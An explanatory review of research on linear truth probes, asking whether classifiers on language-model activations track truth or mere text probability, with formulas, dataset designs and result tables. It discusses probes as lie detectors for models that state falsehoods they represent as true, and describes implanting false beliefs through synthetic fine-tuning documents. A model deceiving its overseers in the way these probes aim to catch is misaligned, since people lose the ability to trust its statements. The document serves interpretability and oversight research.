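# Do truth probes track whether a statement is true, or how probable its text is?

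## What a truth probe measures, and how text probability can imitate truth

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal state to sort statements into true and false. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. As it processes a sentence, it computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, at every layer for every token. The probe receives only one of these vectors, without the words of the sentence or anything the model would answer about it. If the probe can still tell true statements like "Paris is in France" from false ones like "Paris is in Japan", then the vectors for true and false statements differ in some way.

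Researchers disagree about what such a probe detects. They would like it to detect truth, or at least the model's own record of what is true, because it could then catch a model producing a falsehood when its activations contain the right answer. But models learn by predicting text, and true sentences are often more probable than false ones. A probe that detected only the model's estimate of how probable a text is would therefore pass many of the same tests as one that detected truth.

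Two papers made these probes prominent. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained one without truth labels, aiming to find what a model knows rather than what it says. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used labelled statements. They also gave a reason to expect a model to represent whether a statement is true, since this would help it predict the next words. After "The sun orbits the Earth", for example, a text is fairly likely to call this an old misconception, whereas after the true version it is more likely to turn to the other planets.

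### Building and scoring a probe

Azaria and Mitchell began with 6,084 statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. For most topics, they filled a sentence template from a table ("hydrogen has atomic number 1") and made the false version by using the value from another row (34). They ran each statement through two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B, and recorded the activation over the last token. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, had to recover that token position from the code. The last token is the natural choice because information in these models flows only forward, so the vector over the first word of a sentence cannot reflect anything that comes later, as Levinstein and Herrmann explain in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, instead use the activation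 over the full stop after the last word. They found that the largest differences between activations over the last word sometimes reflect only which word it is, so that sentences ending in "China" group together whether they are true or false.

Azaria and Mitchell then trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. A probe that has only learned what true sentences about cities look like should not work on sentences about animals. At the best layer of each model, average accuracy was 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama 2, compared with 50% for guessing.

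What a probe measures can depend on which layer it reads. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that probe accuracy peaks in the middle layers in every model and dataset it covers. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes on early layers mostly pick up polarity, meaning whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance, while the general truth direction explained about 0.1.

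Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was a small neural network. Most later work uses a linear one, usually logistic regression:

$$p(x) = \sigma(w^\top x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, and training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until $p(x)$ is near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. The vector $w$ is the truth direction, and moving an activation along it raises $p(x)$. Logistic probes are still the standard tool. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fit them on 800 true and 800 false statements to test whether Llama 3.3 70B represents a false claim as true while playing a historical figure who believed it.

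Marks and Tegmark proposed a simpler recipe, the mass-mean probe, which needs no optimisation. Take the mean activation $\mu^+$ of the true statements and the mean $\mu^-$ of the false ones, and use the difference as the direction:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top x)$$

(They centre the data first, so there is no offset.) Their reason is that logistic regression finds the boundary that best separates the training data, and if some other feature overlaps with truth in activation space, the probe's direction will tilt away from that feature. The tilted direction classifies well but no longer points along truth. When the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, they restore the tilt by multiplying by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which gives $\sigma(\theta^\top \Sigma^{-1} x)$.

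The label-free method of Burns and colleagues is contrast-consistent search (CCS). It takes a yes–no question and writes it out twice, once with each answer. Call the two texts $x^+$ and $x^-$. One of them must be true and the other false, so a truth score should give them values that sum to one. CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "yes" texts from the first and of all the "no" texts from the second, to hide which answer each text ends in, and then minimises

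$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term penalizes inconsistency and the second penalizes low confidence. Without the second term, a probe could score every statement 0.5 and have zero loss. With it, a pair scored 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, while a pair scored 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01. Averaged over ten datasets, CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for choosing the answer to which the model gave the higher calibrated probability and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels.

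Accuracy depends on the threshold that separates "true" from "false", and a threshold that works well on one dataset may work badly on another. Many papers therefore report AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When Azaria and Mitchell tested their classifier on sentences that OPT had written, the last-layer version ranked them fairly well, with an AUC of 0.76, but it called too many of them true, so its accuracy was only 62%.

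### Where probability comes in

A model trained to predict text has to represent what is probable, and many of the false statements in these datasets are odd as well as false. Servedio and colleagues criticize sentences about flying zebras, which come from swapping table entries at random. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), classifiers that see only a statement's words and word sequences, with no language model, score close to chance on most truth datasets, so the oddity does not lie in the wording itself. Noticing that zebras and flying do not go together takes some knowledge of what people write, and a language model has a great deal of that knowledge.

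The smallest example that distinguishes the two interpretations has four sentences. It compares two hypothetical ideal probes. One scores true sentences 1 and false sentences 0. The other scores a sentence 1 if its log-probability is above −16 and 0 otherwise. The log-probabilities in the table are invented.

| | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | "Paris is in France": true, log-probability −9. Truth reader 1, probability reader 1 | "Paris is in Japan": false, log-probability −17. Truth reader 0, probability reader 0 |
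| **Negated** | "Paris is not in France": false, log-probability −15. Truth reader 0, probability reader 1 | "Paris is not in Japan": true, log-probability −19. Truth reader 1, probability reader 0 |

The two probes agree on both sentences in the top row and disagree on both in the bottom row. The probability reader has an AUC of 1 on the plain pair, 0 on the negated pair and 0.5 on all four sentences together, while the truth reader has an AUC of 1 in every case.

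The numbers above are made up, but the pattern is real. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B gave a statement and whether the statement was true. For statements about cities, the correlation was 0.85, and for their negations it was −0.63. For statements about the meaning of Spanish words, it was 0.95, and for their negations −0.89. Given the words "The city of Paris is not in", the model still rated "France" the most probable country to come next. The word "not" does little to weaken the association between Paris and France, and people rarely have reason to write that Paris is not in Japan.

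The table also shows why a linear probe's success is better evidence than a neural network's. Suppose the activations encoded only how strongly Paris is associated with the country and whether the sentence contains "not". No weighted sum of these two features can classify all four cells correctly, because a weight that scores France above Japan in the top row also does so in the bottom row, where Japan should score higher. So if a linear probe classifies all four correctly, the model must already have combined the features into something closer to truth, whereas a neural-network probe could combine them itself.

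### Four things that "likely" can mean

So far "probability" has meant the probability of the whole sentence, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. On its own, this is a poor guide to truth because it falls with every added word, and falls further when the word is rare. Azaria and Mitchell found that OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" a probability of about 5 in 10 million, but "The world is round and rotates" only about 3 in 100 billion. Perplexity corrects for length. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower perplexity means a higher average log-probability. If each word in the table above is one token and a full stop adds another, the perplexities are about 6 and 30 for the plain pair and 12 and 24 for the negated one. "Paris is not in Japan" now ranks as more probable than "Paris is in Japan", and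 the probability reader's AUC on all four sentences rises from 0.5 to 0.75 with the same model.

In a second sense, text probability is the probability of the last token alone, given the words before it, such as "France" after "Paris is in". When two sentences differ only in their final word, the gap between them is the same in both senses, because the probability of the earlier words cancels. The gap of 8 in the top row means that "France" is about 3,000 times as probable as "Japan". When sentences begin differently, the two measures can differ, since a long and unusual sentence may be improbable as a whole but end in the only word that could finish it. Marks and Tegmark's "likely" dataset varies the probability of the last token, using non-factual texts that end in either the most probable or the 100th most probable token.

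The third is answer mass, a notion that Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, set apart from the probability of any one string. For a question $q$ and an answer $a$ it is

$$m_q(a) = \sum_{y \text{ gives answer } a} P(y \mid q)$$

where $y$ runs over every continuation that amounts to the answer $a$, however worded. One can estimate it by sampling many replies and counting, or by listing the options and comparing the probabilities of their letters. Azaria and Mitchell had already noticed why it can differ from string probability: there may be many ways to finish a sentence correctly and few ways to finish it wrongly. Say a model spreads 0.6 of its probability evenly over five wordings of the right answer and puts 0.3 on a single wording of the wrong one. The most probable string is then wrong, while the right answer has twice the mass.

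Last, "likely" can mean that people often make the claim in the model's training text. The model's output probabilities are only an indirect sign of how often they do. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) lists corpus frequency, style and topic among the things that natural text mixes up with truth, and builds an artificial world of simple facts to avoid them. Some truths are too obvious to be worth writing down. Azaria and Mitchell give the example that Jennifer Aniston is a female person. OPT gave this statement a lower probability than the false statement that she is not an actress.

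A test that rules out one of these may not rule out the others. A probe that reads string probability fails on the negated sentences, but one that reads answer mass does not. Asked whether it is true that Paris is not in France, a competent model puts most of its probability on "no", so answer mass agrees with truth in all four cells of the table. CCS doesn't separate answer mass from truth either. If only "yes" and "no" count as answers, their probabilities also sum to one, and for an easy question one is near 0 and the other near 1, so answer mass gives a low CCS loss. The likely dataset contains no questions, so it doesn't test for answer mass.

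### Truth and what the model takes to be true

A probe is trained on the model's activations to predict labels that record whether each statement is actually true. If the model is wrong about a statement and its activations don't contain the right answer, no probe can find it there. This problem is hard to see in most datasets, because researchers choose simple facts that the model is very likely to know. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that their statements cannot separate "true" from "uncontroversial" or "widely believed". *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* raises this doubt much more forcefully.

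In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a model to treat false claims as true. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that all assumed a false fact, such as that cakes bake at 450 °F rather than 350 °F, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Then they trained a logistic probe on unrelated general knowledge and applied it to the implanted claim. Except for the most egregious falsehoods, such as a new law of gravity, the probe mostly scored the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. The probe was therefore tracking something about the model rather than whether the claim was true. That could still be text probability, because training on 40,000 documents also makes the false claim more probable in all four senses. A persuasive system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) also flipped the probe's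 classifications, although the prompted models often dropped the claim when challenged, which makes it harder to treat a probe's output as a measure of settled belief.

Researchers have become careful about the word "belief". Sturgeon and colleagues use it as shorthand for what probes and behavioural tests show, and grant that their probes may track coherence, or the likelihood of a statement appearing. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as the stance that its ordinary assistant persona states consistently when it has no incentive to lie, and checks this by drawing five replies to each question. This definition is workable, but a high answer mass would also make the five replies agree. On questions chosen this way, it would be very hard to distinguish a probe for default belief from a probe for answer mass.

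## The evidence that probes find more than text probability

Testing whether a probe tracks truth or text probability requires statements that are true but improbable, or false but probable. Marks and Tegmark built several sets of such statements in 2023 and 2024 and tested probes on the LLaMA-2 models. Those models are old, but researchers were still training probes on the same statements in 2026.

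### Negated sentences and number comparisons

One set has 1,496 statements about which country a big city is in, half of them true. For the false ones, Marks and Tegmark drew the wrong countries in proportion to how often each country was a right answer. Sentences ending in "China" are therefore true about as often as they are false, and a probe can't tell them apart by the country's name alone. Another set has 354 statements that give the meaning of a Spanish word. Both sets also have a version in which every sentence contains "not". Two more sets, with 1,980 statements each, compare numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. One uses "larger", as in "Seventy-six is larger than fifty-five", and the other uses "smaller".

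Truth correlates with log-probability positively in the plain sentences, negatively in the negated ones, and hardly at all in the number comparisons. So a probe that tracks probability should do worse than guessing on the negated sets, and training on number comparisons should not produce such a probe, because probability doesn't help there.

*How High Is 0.6?* lists the published accuracies of the mass-mean probes next to those of its words-only classifiers, which had the same training sentences:

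| Trained on | Tested on | Truth–probability correlation in the test set | Words only | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negated cities | Negated Spanish | −0.89 | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Spanish | 0.95 | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities | Negated cities | −0.63 | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger" | "Smaller" | about 0 | 0% | 7% | 55% |

The top row is the best single piece of evidence that probes find more than text probability. On negated Spanish sentences, the true statement is usually the less probable one, yet the probe gets nearly all of them right on a topic it wasn't trained on. The probe can't be doing this by combining word association with the presence of "not" itself, because it is linear. The second row is also good evidence. A probe that tracked text probability would do well on plain Spanish sentences, but it is hard to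 see how training on statements about numbers could produce such a probe.

The two lower rows are failures, and bad ones. A score of 7% means that the probe has the answer backwards almost every time. Marks and Tegmark's explanation is that the direction a probe finds in a narrow dataset is a mixture. Suppose that the model represents truth along a direction $t$, and some other feature along a direction $f$ at right angles to it. In the plain city statements the other feature goes along with truth, so the mean of the true statements differs from the mean of the false ones by $t + f$. In the negated statements it goes against truth, and the difference is $t - f$. How well a probe trained on the first set separates the second then depends on

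$$(t+f)\cdot(t-f) = |t|^2 - |f|^2$$

If truth is the stronger feature, this is positive and the probe transfers. If the other feature is stronger, the probe's labels are reversed. Training on both sets together cancels $f$ and leaves $t$, which fits the success in the top row. This explanation also fits the results from the older LLaMA-13B, where the directions for plain and negated cities were roughly at right angles (as equal strengths would give) and the directions for "larger" and "smaller" were nearly opposite.

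For cities, $f$ could well be text probability. If so, it outweighs truth in the 70B model, where the city probe scores only 37% on negated cities. That is surprising, because Marks and Tegmark found that probes on larger models generally transfer better. For numbers, $f$ must be something else. It may be whether the first number is larger, which makes a "larger" sentence true and a "smaller" sentence false. The words-only classifier makes the same mistake and gets every "smaller" sentence wrong.

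### A probe trained on probability itself

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether probes trained to detect likely text could tell true statements from false ones. They trained these probes on a dataset called "likely", which contains 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens that LLaMA-13B generated without a prompt. The final token of each passage is either the one the model ranked most likely or the one it ranked 100th. Some passages are neither true nor false, such as a likely one from a market report on knitwear that breaks off at "latent demand outlook for", and an unlikely one from a programming question that ends "I have installed python 3.7 together".

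The resulting probes worked on some factual sets, including the plain Spanish one, but did poorly overall. They fell below chance on some sets, especially those where truth and probability are negatively correlated.

The probe scored below chance because it was consistently wrong about negated sentences, so it must have learned something about probability that carries over to them. If it had learned only some quirk of unfinished web text, it would have scored around 50% on sentences about cities. The models therefore do have a probability signal that a probe can read, and a probe trained on statements about cities and their negations behaves quite differently from one that reads that signal.

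This control covers only the probability of the last token, and even that contrast is rather crude. A token ranked 100th often makes the sentence ungrammatical, whereas "Paris is in Japan" is grammatical but false. The passages also don't vary how often people make a given claim. The negated sets do a little better on this, since hardly anyone writes that Paris is not in Japan, but plenty of people write that Paris is in France, which implies it.

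The likely dataset doesn't test answer mass either, and this gap is more serious. Marks and Tegmark considered the possibility that the model has no truth direction, only directions for other features that are sometimes correlated with truth. They rejected it because such a feature would have to correlate with truth in all of their datasets and also affect the model's outputs. Word association and string probability don't correlate with truth in all of the datasets, but answer mass probably does, since on simple facts it follows truth in both plain and negated statements.

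A newer test, in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, partly separates truth from text probability. The prompt shows Llama 3.3 70B a series of questions with wrong answers, along with a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers. The model then assigns a higher probability to the wrong answer to the next question than to the right one. A probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's city and Spanish statements, with their negations, still ranked the right answers higher, with an AUC of 0.98, and a version adapted to chat format scored 1.00. But two probes trained by instructing the model to be honest or dishonest scored 0.40 and 0.59.

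With the misleading examples in the prompt, the model gives more probability to the wrong answer, so the probes were not tracking that probability. They might still have been tracking the answer the model would give without those examples. The same two truth probes also scored only 0.07 and 0.11 on another test, in which the right answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it, so they do not track truth alone, even though they passed the probability test.

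### Pushing activations along the direction

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Marks and Tegmark tested whether changing the activations along a probe's direction changes the model's output. They gave the model two Spanish translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a third for it to label. When the third was false, they added the probe's direction to a small group of activations that earlier experiments had shown to matter for the label. They scaled the direction so that adding it would make the probe score the average false statement like the average true one. When the third was true, they subtracted the direction instead.

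Write $D$ for the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. If $D_F$ and $D_T$ are its averages over false and true statements, and $D_F^*$ is the average over false statements after the change, then the score is

$$\frac{D_F^* - D_F}{D_T - D_F}$$

A score of 0 means that the push had no effect, and 1 means that the model now labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. An early run on LLaMA-13B changed only one layer and tuned the size of the push. In that run, $D_F$ was −0.45 and $D_T$ was 0.55, and one direction raised the false statements to 0.23, a score of 0.68.

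That direction came from the likely dataset. It did about as well as the mass-mean direction from cities, which raised the false statements to 0.25. Something similar happened in the main experiment, where the mass-mean directions scored as follows:

| Direction from | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
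| Cities and negated cities | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely dataset | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The results for the likely direction, which comes from text with no truth value, weaken the case that the experiment picks out truth. On the 13B model, this direction has most of the best truth direction's effect in making the model treat false statements as true, and it beats the direction from both kinds of number comparison. On the 70B model, only one direction does better at that task. The likely direction is clearly worse than the truth directions only at making the 70B model treat true statements as false, where it scores 0.27 and all the others score at least 0.89.

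Marks and Tegmark suggest that the likely direction may work because of the sentences it was tested on. They ran the experiment only on plain Spanish translations, where truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95. They list as an open question why the direction was so effective when the probes it came from were poor classifiers. Part of the answer is that those probes were poor on average but accurate on this set. The correlation explains why a probability probe can sort these sentences, but not why adding its direction changes the model's label. Perhaps the model itself relies on probability when it labels them. Or the mean difference between likely and unlikely passages may include some of the truth direction, for instance if the model represents a wildly wrong word and a false claim in partly the same way.

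A difference between training methods fits the second idea. A mean difference keeps every feature on which the two groups differ, while logistic regression can discard those it does not need, and the logistic-regression direction from the likely dataset scored just 0.05 and 0.08 on the 13B model. But logistic regression also did badly on that model with truth data (0.13 and 0.19 for cities), so this is weak evidence.

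Running the same intervention on negated Spanish sentences would be a better test. If the direction represents only probability, a push towards "probable" should make the model more likely to label those sentences FALSE.

Marks and Tegmark also left a second puzzle in the number rows unexplained. Adding the "smaller" sentences to the training data made the probe better at classifying Spanish translations, but on the 13B model it made the direction much worse at changing the label, and the causal score fell from 0.71 to 0.26. The causal score therefore doesn't simply measure how well a direction captures truth. The transfer results are stronger evidence that probes find more than text probability.

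### False statements that are as plausible as true ones

Servedio and colleagues tried to remove the link between truth and probability rather than reverse it. They went back to Azaria and Mitchell's tables and used perplexity to choose the false statements again. Because perplexity depends on the model, they made a separate dataset for each one.

The procedure starts with a true statement, such as one that names the country a city is in. The model computes the perplexity of this sentence and of every version with another country from the table. If the true version is not among the lowest tenth, Servedio and colleagues drop the fact, on the assumption that the model hasn't learned it. Otherwise they keep the false versions whose perplexity is less than 1.1 times that of the true one, and draw one at random from at most ten of the lowest, with a mild preference for low perplexity. If the true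 sentence has a perplexity of 20, the false one can have any perplexity below 22. No candidate's weight is more than 2.7 times another's, so the cutoff affects the choice more than the weighting does. False statements often ended up with lower perplexity than true ones, and a probe that used only perplexity would have little or no basis for telling them apart.

On the original data, probes at layer 16 of Llama 2 7B averaged about 83% accuracy. On the matched data, they averaged 74% when trained on the original sentences and 77% when trained on matched ones. Even the probes trained only on original sentences therefore kept about three quarters of their margin over guessing. Their accuracy fell only slightly on cities, from 92% to 89%, but dropped from 79% to 58% on animals. With only 116 animal sentences in the matched set, 58% is less than two standard errors above guessing. On the weaker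 OPT-6.7b, the best average fell from 71% to 65%.

Some of the drop may not be due to probability. False statements to which the model assigns a high probability are often harder to classify, so even a probe that tracks truth could get them wrong.

Matching true and false sentences on perplexity can also leave them with very different total probabilities, because perplexity averages over tokens. If a true sentence has eight tokens and a false one has ten, and both have an average log-probability of −3 per token, their perplexities are equal, at about 20, but the false sentence is about 400 times less probable.

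The rule also doesn't control for how strongly the subject is associated with the value. Servedio and colleagues noticed that the models gave certain values a low perplexity regardless of the subject. A false statement can therefore pass because its country is a common answer for any city, while the true one passes because its country is associated with that particular city. A probe that detected the strength of this association could tell the two statements apart even if their perplexities were equal. The probe here is Azaria and Mitchell's neural network, which has three hidden layers, so it could even compute the association from separate pieces of information in the activation. The 74% on matched sentences is therefore weaker evidence of a truth direction than Marks and Tegmark's linear results on negated sentences.

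### The model's own answers

Servedio and colleagues then dropped the templates. They asked each model trivia questions from 14 quiz websites, ten times per question, had GPT-4o mini mark the answers, and kept the questions that the model got right about half the time. They trained the probe on answers to questions from 13 of the sites and tested it on the fourteenth. For Llama 2 7B at layer 16, average accuracy was about 59%, ranging from 54% to 65% across sites. Adjusting the threshold didn't help, and questions from two other collections gave similar results.

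The earlier probes may have depended on plausibility. When the model writes both the true and the false sentences, it was fairly likely to write either kind, so the probe would lose its main cue. The change from templates to free sentences can't explain the worse performance, because the probe was trained on the same kind of text.

The other reading is that the activations don't contain the right answer. Servedio and colleagues chose the questions by treating a mix of right and wrong answers as a sign that the model has stored the fact but is prone to getting it wrong. A model that splits its answers between two candidates, without any information about which is right, would produce the same mix. If that happened here, even a probe that perfectly detected what the model represents as true would score near 50%.

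The second reading seems at least as plausible, and under it the result can't show whether a probe tracks truth or answer mass. On a question that the model gets right half the time, right and wrong answers have about equal mass, so a probe for answer mass would fail too. Servedio and colleagues left out questions that the model almost always answers correctly, which would be a better test if one sampled enough replies to collect the occasional wrong one. On those questions, the model would clearly have the right answer available, and the wrong answer would still be text it had generated.

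## The evidence that probes read probability or another stand-in for truth

A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can get negated ones backwards, as Marks and Tegmark's city probe did on the 70B model. Levinstein and Herrmann had found the same failure a few months earlier in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They concluded, more pessimistically, that the probes had probably not found truth at all and that better training data might not fix this.

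### Negated facts

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's neural-network probe on LLaMA 30b, reading layers 52, 56 and 60 of the model's 60. After training on other topics, the probes correctly classified 81–83% of statements about scientific facts and 72–77% of statements about companies. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 37–41% on the negated facts and 43–56% on the negated company statements, with five of the six results below chance.

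A probe that ignored the "not" would get a negated sentence wrong whenever it got the plain one right, and would score about 18% on the negated facts. A probe for "true and contains no negation" would call every negated sentence false and score about 50%. The actual probes scored between the two, so they had probably learned some mixture. Text probability could be part of it, since it also favors false negated sentences over true ones, but Levinstein and Herrmann did not measure it.

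They then added negated statements from one topic to the training data and tested on the other topic. Accuracy rose to only 53–63%, which they considered surprisingly poor. But the probe they tested on negated facts had trained on about 550 negated sentences and 16,000 affirmative ones. If affirmative sentences separate along $t + f$ and negated ones along $t - f$, a mean difference over that mixture still contains about 93% of $f$. This is only a rough guide, because their probe was a neural network. Marks and Tegmark's successful probes trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements.

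Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, gave an explanation of the failure that is much kinder to probes. In several models, including Gemma-7B and LLaMA3-8B, they found that true and false statements separate within a two-dimensional part of activation space. Roughly, an activation is

$$x \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is an average, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction $t_G$ separates true from false in both kinds of sentence. The polarity direction $t_P$ also separates them, but with the sides swapped when the sentence is negated. The two directions play the same roles as $t$ and $f$ above, so balanced training cancels $t_P$ in the same way. A classifier built on this idea got about 94% of simple statements right. It also worked on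 lies that a model told in short scenarios, though its reported accuracy there ranges from 82% to 95% in different versions of the work.

The polarity direction $t_P$ tracks the product $\tau p$, not whether a sentence contains "not". This product is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both sentences about Japan. An ideal probability reader would sort the four sentences the same way, so $t_P$ may well represent text probability or the strength of the association between Paris and France. The general direction cannot represent either of these, but it could still be a combination of other features. When a reader raised this possibility in an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger agreed that it could not be ruled out without testing many more kinds of text.

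*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* finds that the balance between the two directions changes across the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on plain city statements ranks other plain statements almost perfectly. On negated statements, its AUC is about 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it scores nearly every false statement above nearly every true one. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each direction explains about a third of the truth-related variance. In the middle layers, the general direction dominates, and a probe trained on the same plain statements classifies negated statements well. A probe on an early layer of this model could therefore be tracking text probability, but a probe trained on the same statements in the middle layers is not.

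Layer depth does not explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because they probed the last few layers, where probes on the newer model transfer well. More likely causes are the weaker model, the small share of negated sentences, and Azaria and Mitchell's statements, which are messier than the city templates.

Another result from the same 2026 study is good evidence for a truth direction. A probe trained on single sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52", had a mean AUC of 0.96 at layer 25 across three sets of city statements: plain ones, negated ones, and pairs joined by "and". Because an AUC cannot exceed 1, the AUC on negated statements must have been at least 0.88. Correct sums are presumably more probable than incorrect ones, so a probe that had learned probability from them would have scored false negated statements above true ones.

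But the probes did badly on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names. A probe trained on these statements reached an AUC of 0.82, so the activations contain the answer. A probe trained on the two-city version, which a model can check without counting, reached only 0.57 on the same statements, so it tracks something narrower than truth in general.

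### Properties that go along with truth

Even a probe that handles negation may be tracking something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann argue on conceptual grounds that researchers can label a statement only if they can settle whether it is true, so they have to leave out claims like "France is hexagonal" or "a $15 minimum wage would increase unemployment". The true statements that remain are also verifiable. Most are commonly believed and socially acceptable to assert, and many appear in textbooks. A probe for "true and verifiable" or "true and commonly believed" would pass any test drawn from such data.

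Imperfect labels can favour a probe that reads a stand-in for truth. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's data include the statement that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but not clearly true. If the label follows popular belief, a probe for common belief will do better on that statement than a probe for truth.

This target is much wider than text probability, which isn't on Levinstein and Herrmann's list of possible stand-ins. The worry would remain even if every true and false statement in a dataset were equally probable. It matters in practice because people want to use probes on claims nobody has checked, where a probe for "true" and a probe for "true and verifiable" would give different answers.

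Researchers can rule out possible stand-ins for truth one at a time. Testing a probe on negated sentences can rule out "true and contains no negation". Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts in a model, and the probe mostly scored them as true. This rules out some properties of the outside world, such as whether real textbooks contain the statement. The probe could still have been reading "commonly believed, judging by the training text". Labelled statements alone probably can't rule out every stand-in.

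CCS doesn't need labels, so in principle it can train on disputed claims too. Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS probes on pairs made of a simple sentence and its negation. Their neural-network probes had very low losses but accuracies of only 50–57%. The lowest possible accuracy is 50%, because CCS doesn't determine which side counts as true. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04. It had mostly learned to detect the word "not", which is enough for a low loss.

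Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of each group to prevent this. The subtraction should help with a linear probe, because a weighted sum of the activations then has the same average over both groups and can't be high for all of one and low for all of the other. A neural network can still use other differences between the groups. But *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* reports that the linear probes did no better, with accuracies of 53–56%. They also had low losses, so they had found some other consistent way to split the pairs that had little to do with truth.

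Levinstein and Herrmann argue that no improvement to the procedure would remove the underlying problem, because many properties besides truth are consistent in the way CCS requires. For any statement $x$ and any property $P$,

$$\Pr(x \wedge P(x)) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P(x)) = 1$$

If $P$ is "commonly believed", a probe could score $x$ by the first term and its negation by the second, and be perfectly consistent without isolating truth. The equation is a little less damaging than it looks, because its two terms apply different standards, so the probe has to treat affirmative and negated sentences differently. A probe that scored every sentence by whether it was true and commonly believed would give both a statement and its negation a low score when the truth was obscure, and CCS would penalize that. The penalty doesn't arise for well-known facts. A probe for "believed by most people" would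 satisfy CCS even more easily, since on most familiar questions a majority believes one side or the other.

A probe can also be accurate without showing what the model represents as true. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to an investor who forecasts stocks well by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs, and the uncle does not act on them. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore want evidence that the model uses the pattern the probe has found, which Marks and Tegmark's steering experiments tried to provide.

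### Answer mass

Of all the proposed stand-ins, answer mass has the most direct experimental support. Yu and colleagues propose that the mass $m_q(a)$ of an answer, summed over all its wordings, organizes the directions that probes find. Let $\bar h_q(a)$ be the average activation at the end of answer $a$ to question $q$. Their hypothesis is that a single direction $w$ works for all questions, so that

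$$m_q(a) > m_q(b) \quad\Rightarrow\quad w^\top \bar h_q(a) > w^\top \bar h_q(b)$$

For multiple-choice questions, they estimate the mass from the model's raw scores for the option letters. They average each option's score over different orderings of the options, which gives $s_i$, and then compute

$$m_q(a_i) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

An option whose average score is one unit higher than another's has about 2.7 times its mass.

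Yu and colleagues built two training sets to separate probability mass from correctness. In the aligned set, the right answer to each question had much more mass than the wrong one, and in the conflicting set it had much less. The right answer was the positive example in both. They trained probes on each set and tested them on the same new questions, using four models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families and three benchmarks: ARC-Challenge (science), BBQ (social bias) and SafetyBench (safety). In all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, the probe trained on aligned pairs beat a simple baseline and the one trained on conflicting pairs fell below it.

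The baseline picks the answer with the highest average log-probability per token. On ARC-Challenge, it is right 50–65% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. A probe can therefore score below the baseline and still do better than guessing. So the twelve results show that the training pairs matter a great deal, but not that every probe was fully reversed.

In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues trained probes only on wrong answers. They took the wrong answers with the most and least mass from each of 100 questions, and trained each probe to score the higher-mass answer above the other. They then used the probe to choose among all four answers to each of 1,165 new ARC-Challenge questions. The last column of the table gives the results for probes trained on the pairs with the largest mass gaps, which could include right answers.

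| Model | Baseline | Probe trained on wrong answers only | Probe trained on large mass gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 78% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56% | 81% | 82% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 56% | 70% | 73% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65% | 83% | 87% |

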